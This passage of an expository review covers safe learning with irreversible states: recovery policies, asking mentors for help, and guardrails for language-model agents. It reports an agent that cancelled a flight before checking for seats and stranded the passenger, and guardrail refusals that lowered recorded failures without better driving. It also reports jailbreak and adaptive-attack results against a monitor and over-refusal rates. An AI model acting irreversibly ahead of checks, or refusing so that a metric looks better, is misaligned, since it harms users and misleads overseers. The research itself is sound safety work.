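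Before the trials start, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded failures, some of them staged by driving the robot at the nearest obstacle. During the trials, the task policy trains as if its own proposed action had been carried out, even when the recovery policy overrode it. This relabelling lets the task policy connect a dangerous proposal with what followed. Without the relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

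The researchers tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks. In four, the robot had to get past obstacles or through a maze, in one case using only images. In the other two, an arm had to pull a red block from among others without toppling any, in one case while avoiding a moving obstacle. Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per failure as the next best of five earlier safety methods. It also did about three times as well as the next best method on a real surgical robot, though each method had only three runs. That robot had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles.

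In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure happened, so the monitor had detected the danger. The robot may have been in a dead end by then, or the recovery policy may have been too weak to use a way out that existed. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the monitor's warning to call a human supervisor. That works only if there is still time and the person can do something the robot cannot.

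### When the critic judges the wrong driver

Recovery RL's critic is too cautious because it estimates how safe the system is while the task policy is still learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare it to a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that nobody can drive on them. With an expert ready to take over, the beginner could keep practising. In their version, DEA-RRL, the critic estimates how safe a state is for the recovery policy. If that policy were the best possible, the critic would rule out only actions that lead to dead ends or failure, which is the same boundary that the trimming algorithm gives.

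The proof assumes that every action has a predictable result and that a dead end always leads to failure within $H$ steps. If each step of delay discounts a failure by a factor $\gamma$, a dead end scores at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ and a safe state scores 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 10$, a dead end scores at least 0.387, so a threshold can separate the two, although a learned critic only approximates these scores.

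Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach a target without entering forbidden areas. A run ended at the first violation.

| Task | Reward, no filter | Reward, Recovery RL | Reward, DEA-RRL | Violations, no filter | Violations, Recovery RL | Violations, DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.3% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4 | 7.5 | 20.8 | 51.9% | 0% | 1.8% |
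| PointGoal1 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 75.3% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 73.0% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 90.8% | 22.0% | 4.8% |

On the PointGoal1 task, Recovery RL lost most of the reward and still had more violations than DEA-RRL. On CarGoal1, the greater freedom doubled the violation rate. DEA-RRL had fewer violations than Recovery RL during training on every task except DoggoGoal1, where DEA-RRL had 706 and Recovery RL had 546. These counts exclude failures in the 2 million recorded steps that the researchers used to prepare the critic.

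They also added each filter to a DoggoGoal1 policy already trained without one. Recovery RL's filter overrode the policy in 98.7% of steps. There were no violations, but the reward fell to 0.75. DEA-RRL's filter intervened in 78% of steps, kept the reward at 13.3 and allowed violations in 0.2% of runs.

### Finding the step at which a run went wrong

Someone has to tell a learner which states were beyond recovery, and labelling every step takes a lot of work. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) use a binary search to reduce the number of labels. Their method, PAINT, is for robots that practise for long periods without a person watching. They call a state irreversible if the robot cannot get back to where it started, for example after knocking a mug off the table. A person can pick the mug up, so the state is a dead end only if the robot has no helper.

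Once a run becomes irreversible it stays so, which lets the supervisor find the step where that happened by binary search. If the mug falls at step 700 of a 1,000-step run, the supervisor checks step 500 and finds that the robot could still have recovered, then checks step 750, where it could not, and step 625, where it could. About ten such checks identify the step and label the whole run. The same search would work for other dead ends if somebody could judge the state in the middle of a run, which is easy with a mug on the floor but very hard with a sepsis patient.

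PAINT uses the labels to set a penalty and to train a classifier. The robot receives the penalty, which is worse than any ordinary reward, for every step in an irreversible state, so it learns to stay away from those states. It requests a reset when the classifier estimates a less than 50% chance that its current state is reversible. Only the penalty works as prevention, because the robot has probably already got stuck by the time it requests a reset.

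| Simulated task | What counts as irreversible | Labels PAINT needed | Labels if every step needs one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | 3,260 | 200,000 |
| Moving a mug | Dropping it out of bounds | 1,021 | not tested |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 | not tested |
| Two-legged runner | Landing on its back | 8,748 | 3 million |

With PAINT, the robot needed 80 resets on the mug task and 124 on the peg task, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. The runner needed about 750 resets with PAINT. Xie and colleagues had not yet tried PAINT on a physical robot.

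### Missed dead ends and false ones

A learner can miss a dead end or see one where there is none. A miss leads to a failure, but during resettable trials the failure also corrects the mistake. False dead ends are harder to correct because the learner avoids them. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of Recovery RL's caution to this, since the robot never collects the experience that would correct its critic. A false dead end can also be harmless. In the maze, PAINT's classifier wrongly marked areas away from the route to the goal as irreversible, which kept the robot from exploring places it did not need to visit.

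Learners are likely to miss dead ends that are rare in the training data. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports that policies learned for one planning puzzle failed on instances larger than those they had trained on, apparently because the learners had sampled too few dead ends. When the researchers calculated the values exactly, the policy solved every test instance. PAINT has a related weakness. If the robot meets no irreversible states until late in training, the classifier may fail to recognise the first ones, and the robot can stay stuck for a long time before it asks for help.

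Other recent work reduces the harm from treating a recoverable state as final. Robot navigation programs usually restart a training run after the first collision. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restarted a simulated robot's run only after the second. The share of test runs that succeeded rose from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in a new one, even though any collision in the tests counted as a failure. Continuing after the first collision had given the robot more practice in the places where it most often crashed. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) identifies difficult states by detecting when a robot has stopped making progress, and draws on the idea that a small disturbance can free a stuck system.

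How a method treats actions missing from the data affects whether it misses dead ends or reports false ones. Learned values are often too optimistic, which hides dead ends. Killian and colleagues counter this with a penalty that lowers the value of unrecorded treatments, but too large a penalty can make a state look hopeless just because little has been tried there. Zhang and colleagues let the recovery policy try an unrecorded action when every known one is unsafe, much as a doctor might try an experimental treatment on a patient whom standard care cannot save. A version limited to recorded actions was less safe.

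In a hospital, the harm from a false dead end depends on how staff respond to the flag. Among 1,000 patients with the study's death rate, about three of those with red flags four hours before the end of their records would survive. If the flag brings a senior doctor to the bedside, those three get extra attention. If staff stop treatment, the three may die, and the next set of records will then show three more deaths that seem to confirm the flag. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using their method alone to deny a patient treatment, and say that even a red flag does not prove a dead end.

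## What a learner can guarantee when some mistakes are permanent

The learners in the last section had old records to study or a simulator that engineers could restart. A robot alone in an unfamiliar place may have neither, and it can't learn from a mistake that destroys it. Most proven guarantees for learning programs don't cover this case because they assume that the learner can recover from any mistake.

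### Regret and traps

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. A good learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If its regret is 100 points after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 points after a million, its average regret has fallen from 0.01 points per round to 0.001.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example in which no learner can guarantee sublinear regret. In one world, an agent earns 1 point per round as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a second state and earns nothing from then on. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has to guess with its first action, and a wrong guess is permanent. In at least one of the worlds, its chance of guessing wrong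 is 50% or more, so its expected regret there grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The second state is a trap, which in this literature means a dead end where the failure is a permanent loss of reward. Theorists usually rule traps out by assuming that the learner can get from any state to any other, or that somebody resets it from time to time. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) makes a slightly looser assumption, which also allows states that the learner sooner or later leaves for good. Where actions have no lasting effects, limiting the loss from a single mistake is enough, and *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) does this in studying how a program can learn to correct an expert's answers.

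Trying everything is a sensible way to learn under assumptions that rule out traps, but it is ruinous when traps exist. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently varied environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Why an agent that must become optimal is in danger

A more modest aim is to do as well as possible from the agent's current situation, whatever it has already lost. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this aim is dangerous.

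The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each round and never restarts. The environment can be any one whose probabilities a computer could calculate. A policy's value is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever has a value of 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy is certain to approach the best value available from its current position. An agent in a trap meets this standard easily, since no other policy would do better from there.

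The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly the maximum reward forever. Then, for any event, it is certain that the event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The event can be the agent's own destruction. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only nine times, although the chance to try it keeps coming back.
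2. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one until the tenth try and then pays the maximum reward forever. A computer could calculate this environment too, and nothing the agent has seen rules it out.
3. In the second environment, the agent keeps passing up a heaven that is one try away, so it is not optimal there. This contradicts the requirement that it become optimal in every environment. The agent must therefore try everything again and again without end.
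4. If one of those things has at least a chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls to zero.

The agent avoids destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point it never again has a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. That is an interpretation and not part of the proof, since the theorem would also hold for an agent whose owner had locked away everything dangerous and left it everything it needed.

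The theorem does not establish when the destruction will happen, and it does not apply to agents with weaker aims. A co-author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it. That kept him safer, but he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful, so he had given up on asymptotic optimality.

An agent that maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs can also stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a try in round 100 gives 0, the chance that the action will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46, so the agent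 takes only the safe action from then on, even though this may be a mistake and it has no guarantee of finding out.

### Letting an adviser take the doubtful actions

Kosoy avoids this problem by letting the agent hand a decision to an adviser, who acts in its place while it watches. In the two-world example, one such decision is enough. If the adviser takes action *a*, the agent knows that *a* is safe and can repeat it forever.

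In general, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the adviser behaves. At regular intervals it picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any other hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the adviser would never take that action in the current situation. If so, it delegates to the adviser.

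The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small fixed chance of choosing an action that is best in the long run. It can otherwise be mediocre, and the agent can eventually outperform it. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, Kosoy's limit on the number of delegations grows about tenfold, while the limit on average regret per round falls tenfold. Both limits rise as the list of hypotheses gets longer.

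Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for environments that no finite list of states can describe. It defers to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and hardly ever defers. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with traps, where a trapped agent lost 30 points every round forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred in about 7% of steps and scored higher than the mentor. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

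Mentee explores safely, but it can still enter a trap while acting on a mistaken belief. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that reduces this risk. The agent takes the most probable models of the world until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. If the percentage is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, leaving any such event to the mentor. The designers don't have to list the failures they fear, but the agent will also avoid harmless new events. Computing this policy is intractable in general.

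### Asking less and less often

Suppose an agent makes $T$ decisions and each has a $1/\sqrt{T}$ chance of causing a catastrophe. As $T$ grows, the average risk approaches zero, which would satisfy an ordinary regret guarantee. But the risks add up to $\sqrt{T}$, so a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore score an agent by its chance of getting through the whole run,

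$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance that action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ avoids catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet. Regret is the mentor's score minus the agent's. The agent never observes these chances, since in life people see only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns by asking the mentor what to do.

The agent also needs some way to apply old advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's policy is $\pi$, then for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

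$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

In words, advice given for $x'$ is almost as safe in $x$ if the two are close together. They call this local generalisation.

They prove that, even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, an agent must in general either keep asking for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose situations are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and $L$ is 1. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe. The other has a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Which action is safe varies at random from section to section, so advice about one section is useless in the next.

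An agent that asks for advice 1,000 times in a million rounds gets none in at least 9,000 of the sections. It guesses wrong in about half of those, so it takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions. None of these is very dangerous by itself, and their average risk of catastrophe is 1 in 40,000. But the risks add up to 11.25, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is $e^{-11.25}$, or about 1 in 77,000.

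The proof needs a mentor whose choices follow no simple pattern. The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough for an ordinary program to learn. The algorithm for this case has two parts. The first uses a standard learning method to predict the mentor's action, and asks the mentor at random times to check its predictions. The second finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor, when asked, chose the action the agent is now considering. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor what to do. The first part limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits how bad each one can be. As the planned run gets longer, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks approach zero.

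In this model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can also earn a high reward in a world its actions permanently change, even with infinitely many states, which the earlier work had left open. The paper compares the agent with a mentor that starts from the same place and acts independently, so if the agent enters a trap the mentor avoids, every round it spends there counts against it. The proof shows that an agent that can avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense also reaches states about as good as the mentor's, so its average reward approaches the mentor's. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it is not guaranteed to do better than a mediocre mentor.

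The guarantee takes effect very slowly. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, the limit on questions over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the limit for a million rounds is about 3% of the rounds when $n$ is 1 and 53% when $n$ is 10. When $n$ is 10, the limit falls to a tenth of the rounds only after $10^{22}$ rounds. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest giving the agent recorded examples to start from.

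### When there is no mentor

There may be too many AI systems in use for each to have a human supervisor. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can't ask for help. In each round it either abstains and earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes at a rate of at most $L$ as situations become less familiar.

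Some caution is necessary, because an agent that commits in the first round without looking at the situation can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution alone can't work if every situation is far from familiar. Suppose $L$ = 1, the run lasts 1,000 rounds, and every situation is at a distance of 1,000. Committing might earn 1 point every time or lose 999, and the agent can find out which only by committing. It may miss 1,000 points if it never commits or lose 999 if it commits once, so its regret may be about as large as the number of rounds either way.

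Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut let the agent experiment inside a trusted region around what it knows. The region's radius is $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so it is about 14 for a million rounds. The agent divides the region into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that committing there does harm. It always abstains outside the region. Its average regret approaches zero as long as the mix of situations stays the same.

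The run is long enough for the agent to make up for mistakes inside the region. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a long enough run can make up for any loss in their model, so the model does not include true traps.

### A robot at a flooded ford

A delivery robot comes to a ford deeper than any it has crossed. It can cross, ask a remote operator, or wait for the water to fall. Losing the robot would cost 20,000, waiting costs 50, and a call to the operator costs 5. Let $p$ be the chance that crossing would destroy the robot, and suppose for now that the operator can always tell whether it would. On average, crossing costs $20{,}000p$. Asking costs $5 + 50p$ on average, because the robot still has to wait if the operator says no.

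| Chance that crossing destroys the robot | Cross | Ask | Wait | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 5 | 50 | Cross |
| 0.2% | 40 | 5.1 | 50 | Ask |
| 50% | 10,000 | 30 | 50 | Ask |
| 95% | 19,000 | 52.5 | 50 | Wait |

The robot should cross if the risk $p$ is below about 0.025%, wait if it is above 90%, and ask the operator in between. To estimate $p$, it can use earlier advice. Suppose the operator once approved a crossing in 20 cm of water that was certain to be safe, and each extra centimetre adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the risk. At 21 cm, the robot can cross without asking. At 40 cm, the risk could be as high as 0.2%, so it should ask.

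If the operator doesn't answer, crossing at 40 cm has an expected loss of 40 and waiting has a loss of 50, so a robot that only compares expected losses will cross. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a second test in its rule for AI agents that act on stored information. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is acceptable and the probability of serious harm is below a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.1%, the robot waits. Waiting makes sense if money can't replace what would be lost, such as the only dose of a medicine.

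### How much depends on the assumptions

Real operators make mistakes. If this one wrongly approves 1% of the crossings that would destroy the robot, asking is better than waiting only when $p$ is below about 18%, compared with 90% for a perfect operator. Plaut and colleagues think that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system if no such mentor exists.

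How the agent asks for help also matters. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if the mentor would never carry it out, perhaps because it is too complicated. An operator who takes over the controls may therefore be safer than one who only approves the robot's plan.

The assumption about similar situations can fail without warning. If a flood has washed away the bed of the ford, 21 cm of muddy water may look just as it did before. The robot crosses without asking because its measure of similarity leaves out the state of the bed. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar problem with X-rays. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would normally carry almost the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place them far apart. The agent does not need to know the whole measure, but it must reliably recognise unfamiliar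 situations, which is still a major open problem in machine learning.

Abstaining may not be safe either. If the water is rising and there is a 1% chance that it will sweep the waiting robot away, the expected loss from waiting is 250 instead of 50. With no operator to ask, crossing then has the lower expected loss up to a risk of 1.25%, up from 0.25%. Liaw and Plaut's model excludes such cases by assuming that abstaining always earns 0.

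An agent can also abstain too late. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an early irreversible step in a long task limits which corrections are possible later. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found this problem when they tested 17 language models with access to software tools. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 got fewer than half. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at abstaining when they should.

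Some of the agents took an irreversible step before they noticed the reason to stop. One agent was asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. It cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and reported that the rebooking had failed, which left the passenger with no flight. The agent could have looked for a seat before cancelling.

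## Guardrails for language-model agents that look several steps ahead

A guardrail is a program that reads a language model's inputs or outputs during use and blocks those that look unsafe, such as instructions for building a bomb. Most guardrails check one step at a time. Such a check would have found nothing wrong when the agent cancelled a flight before looking for a seat, because the agent had done only what the passenger asked. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that an output can pass such a check and still lead to a state from which harm is unavoidable. They propose instead a safety filter with a monitor that would account for how the person might respond and a fallback policy that would supply a safer output.

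In one example, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot says to put the kernels in a bowl, cover it with a plate and microwave it for four minutes. A child who follows these harmless-looking instructions with a metal bowl could start a fire. With a working filter, the chatbot would have specified a microwave-safe bowl.

### A conversation as a control problem

Bajcsy and Fisac define the state as the model's internal record of the conversation and anything else it has observed. An action is the model's next output, such as a sentence or an online purchase. The failure set contains the states in which a person has suffered serious harm, such as injury or financial ruin. A chatbot rarely observes the harm itself, so in practice the set has to include every state in which the record suggests harm may have happened.

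The person's responses take the place of the disturbance. Leaving chance aside, the safety value of a record $z$ is

$$V(z) = \min\{\,l(z),\ \max_a \min_{h \in H(z)} V(z')\,\},$$

where $a$ is the model's output, $h$ is the person's response, $H(z)$ is the set of responses the designer allows for, and $z'$ is the record afterwards. This is the worst-case equation for the car on a wet road, with a person instead of the rain.

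The choice of $H(z)$ determines where the dead ends are. If it covers only people who know not to microwave metal, the popcorn instructions are safe. If it includes a child who ignores every warning, the conversation may be a dead end from the first message. It is more useful to assume a child who follows instructions but knows nothing about metal. For that child, "take a bowl" does not create a dead end, because the chatbot can still mention metal in its next message. Its last chance to warn the child is in the message that gives the cooking time, since the child may then press start and stop reading.

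Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for the failure set: rules that designers write for everyone, common sense a model has learned from its training data, explicit feedback from a user (about a severe allergy, for instance), and needs inferred from a user's behaviour. When they showed GPT-4 the popcorn conversation and asked whether the user might have come to harm, its answer included the possibility that the bowl was not microwave-safe. They did not build a filter, but their safety proof covers any person who stays within $H(z)$, provided the monitor is accurate. A learned monitor is only approximately accurate, so they expect statistical assurances at best for the foreseeable future.

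### Training a guardrail on outcomes

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), including Bajcsy and Fisac, built a guardrail called ReGuard. It is a small language model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, retrained by trial and error in a simulator. It takes a text description of the situation and scores each possible answer. During training, the simulator carries out an answer and measures how far the new state is from failure. Training uses the discounted equation that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019, so the score comes to estimate how close the system will ever get to failure if it takes that answer now and ReGuard's best answers afterwards.

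Both parts of the filter use these scores. The monitor rejects an answer with a negative score, and the fallback policy picks the answer with the highest score. Each score assumes that this fallback will take over next, so the monitor learns which situations this particular fallback can recover from.

In the main test, a simulated car travels at a constant 10 m/s with a minimum turning radius of 12 m. Every half second, or 5 m, the model reads the distances to two obstacles and the edges of the road, then chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. Hitting an obstacle or leaving the road is a failure. For driving, the researchers added a goal to the training rule, so the scores also reward reaching the end of the course. The table shows the results when each system steered the car at every step. A few runs neither failed nor reached the end.

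| System that steers | Reached the end | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained on single answers, marked by that guardrail | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on single answers, marked by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard scored fairly close to the guardrail that had access to the true state, although ReGuard had only text. The two OpenAI models had no training on the task. Newer models have since replaced both, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do.

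ReGuard's monitor approved 99% of the actions after which its fallback kept the car safe, but rejected only 56% of those after which the fallback failed. It overestimated what its fallback could do, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. One way to counter this would be to train the scores to be slightly too low, as Givens and colleagues did with their value functions. GPT-5 erred in the other direction, rejecting 92% of the unsafe actions but also 94% of those after which the best available fallback could have kept the car safe.

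### A warning that comes too late

Pandya and colleagues next used the guardrails as filters around three open language models of increasing size. Each model drove until a monitor flagged a problem. For comparison, they trained a version of Llama Guard, an established guardrail, on 200,000 driving examples to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Because Llama Guard has no recovery policy, they paired it with the policy in the table's second row, which had reached the end in 81.9% of runs when it steered alone. The driving models did not do substantially better with this pair as a filter than with no filter.

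The recovery policy was good, but the monitor triggered it too late. Suppose the car is heading straight at the edge of the road from 14 m away and needs 12 m to turn. It must start turning now, because going straight takes it to 9 m, where it is in a dead end. A monitor that looks only one step ahead allows this because a car 9 m from the edge has not crashed. It allows the next step, to 4 m, for the same reason. At 4 m it finally gives a warning, because going straight would take the car off the road, but by then even the sharpest turn would too. The warning comes two decisions after the last one that could have saved the car, so a better recovery policy would not help.

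ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three driving models. The researchers trained it only once and did not need access to the driving models' internals. Its advantage over the pair came from learning the monitor and the fallback together, so that it intervened early enough for the fallback to work.

### Why refusing to act looked safe

Used alone, Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate in this test. When it detected danger, it refused to act, which ended the simulation before the car could crash, so the run did not count as a failure. It did not increase the number of cars that reached the end compared with having no guardrail.

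Suppose an unguarded model finishes 40 runs out of 100 and crashes in the other 60, and a monitor stops each of those 60 one step before the crash. The recorded failure rate falls from 60% to zero, although the model drives no better. A real car keeps moving when its software gives no answer, so all 60 would still leave the road. A fair test has to keep the simulation running after the monitor intervenes.

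Refusal works where doing nothing is safe, as when a chatbot declines to explain how to build a bomb. In the group's second test, on a simulated shopping site, the agent started with a cart that cost more than the user's $50 budget, and it could remove up to five items before checkout. Refusing to act was a failure here because it would leave the user with the full bill.

A cart is in a dead end if its total would still exceed $50 after the agent used all its remaining moves to remove the most expensive items. Suppose the agent has five moves left and the cart holds five items at $20 and five at $8, or $140 in all. Removing the five $20 items would leave $40. If the agent removes an $8 item first, the total falls to $132, but the cart is now in a dead end, because using the other four moves to remove $20 items would still leave $52. A guardrail that checks only whether the total went down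 would allow that first move.

In the example that Pandya and colleagues describe in detail, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed in this way. It removed items but left more expensive ones in the cart at checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o both removed the right five items. Over the whole test, ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven carts out of eight, while the model that ReGuard started from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to settle much, since seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%.

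In a third test, another language model played the driver, standing in for the person in Bajcsy and Fisac's argument, and ReGuard could only give it advice in full sentences. The researchers told ReGuard the correct steering action, so it only had to find words the driver would follow. When ReGuard gave advice only at moments its monitor flagged as dangerous, the share of runs that failed fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver instructed to do the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. A fallback that works through a person therefore depends on that person following the advice. Bajcsy and Fisac also warn that the methods that help a system anticipate people's reactions could help it manipulate them.

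### Steering a model's internal state

Other researchers apply the idea inside the language model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, for each one. As the text grows, the hidden states form a path that a filter can monitor and change.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) describes a safety value function learned over the hidden states of five open models. The failure set is offensive text, as judged by a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. On average, the monitor raised the alarm 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive text was complete. A version trained only on how each response ended usually raised it later. With gpt-oss-20b, for example, that version's first alarm came at about token 29 instead of token 12.

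When Karnik and Bansal say a harmful ending is inevitable once their value function is negative, they mean inevitable if nobody intervenes. Their function leaves out the maximum over actions, so these states are not dead ends. A program can always stop the text, and their experiments show that it can often redirect the text. When the value is low, their filter tries small random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the highest value. With this filter, the classifier accepted between 54% and 85% of the responses that would otherwise have been offensive, depending on the model.

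The monitor also raises many false alarms. With Llama 2, it caught 98% of offensive responses but flagged 25% of harmless ones. In one test set, about 14% of Llama 2's responses were offensive. At that rate, 1,000 responses would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones. A false alarm may do little harm if the steered text is still useful, but it isn't always. In one example, Llama 2's unsteered response was about a sexual assault, and its steered response was a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm. This counts as a success for the filter because the failure set contains offensive text but not nonsense.

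*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a control barrier function, a network trained to return a positive number for hidden states from safe responses and a negative number for those from harmful ones. When the number turns negative, the method, BarrierSteer, makes the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies the barrier condition. The calculation concerns only the current token and does not forecast the rest of the text. The barrier can still react early because every token of a harmful response is labelled "harmful" in the training data, including the innocent-looking ones at the start.

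The researchers trained the barrier on nine known ways of tricking a model into giving harmful answers and tested it on harmful requests that were not in its training data. They also tested it against an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that get past the barrier.

| Model | Known attacks that worked, before | After | Adaptive attacks that worked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
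| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The defence stopped nearly all the known attacks but was less reliable against an attacker who could adjust to it. On Gemma, its success against these adaptive attacks also varied widely between training runs. Stronger steering helps, but it can also make the model refuse more harmless requests. On Qwen2, the strongest setting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks to about 3% but raised such refusals from 28% to 77%. Even at the normal setting, Qwen2's score on a school mathematics test fell from 25% to 13%, though the other three models lost little or nothing. Tran and colleagues prove that their correction moves the hidden state towards the learned safe region, but this protects the user only if that region corresponds to text that is actually safe.

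In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways of using a model's internals to predict a harmful action before the model takes it. They tested each on a different family of models and reported negative results for all three. As the title suggests, such methods may detect the situation the model is in rather than what it is about to do. That would be a serious weakness in a safety filter, which has to compare different actions in the same situation.

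### Telling the filter what to avoid

ReGuard has one fixed failure set for each task. Training it for the shopping site took 150 hours on a graphics processor. ReGuard also needs a simulator in which the agent can fail many times and the outcome is clear. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many areas where agents work have no such simulator.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tried to avoid retraining for every new rule. Their filter for a simulated robot arm takes camera images and an instruction such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle", and computes safety values for that instruction. They tested it with controllers that ignored the rule:

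- When the arm had to move a block past forbidden objects, collisions fell from 76% of runs to 46%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 100% to 40%.
- When it had to wipe a table, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%.
- When it had to stack three blocks in a given order, the unfiltered controller always took the wrong block first. With the filter, the arm picked blocks in the right order in 80% of runs and finished the stack in 52%.

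The filter did respond to the instruction. In a separate trial of the block-moving task, the controller drove the arm at a forbidden object in one run and at a permitted one in another. The arm touched the permitted object 74% of the time and the forbidden one 26%. With objects absent from the filter's training data, the figures were 60% and 52%, a much smaller difference.

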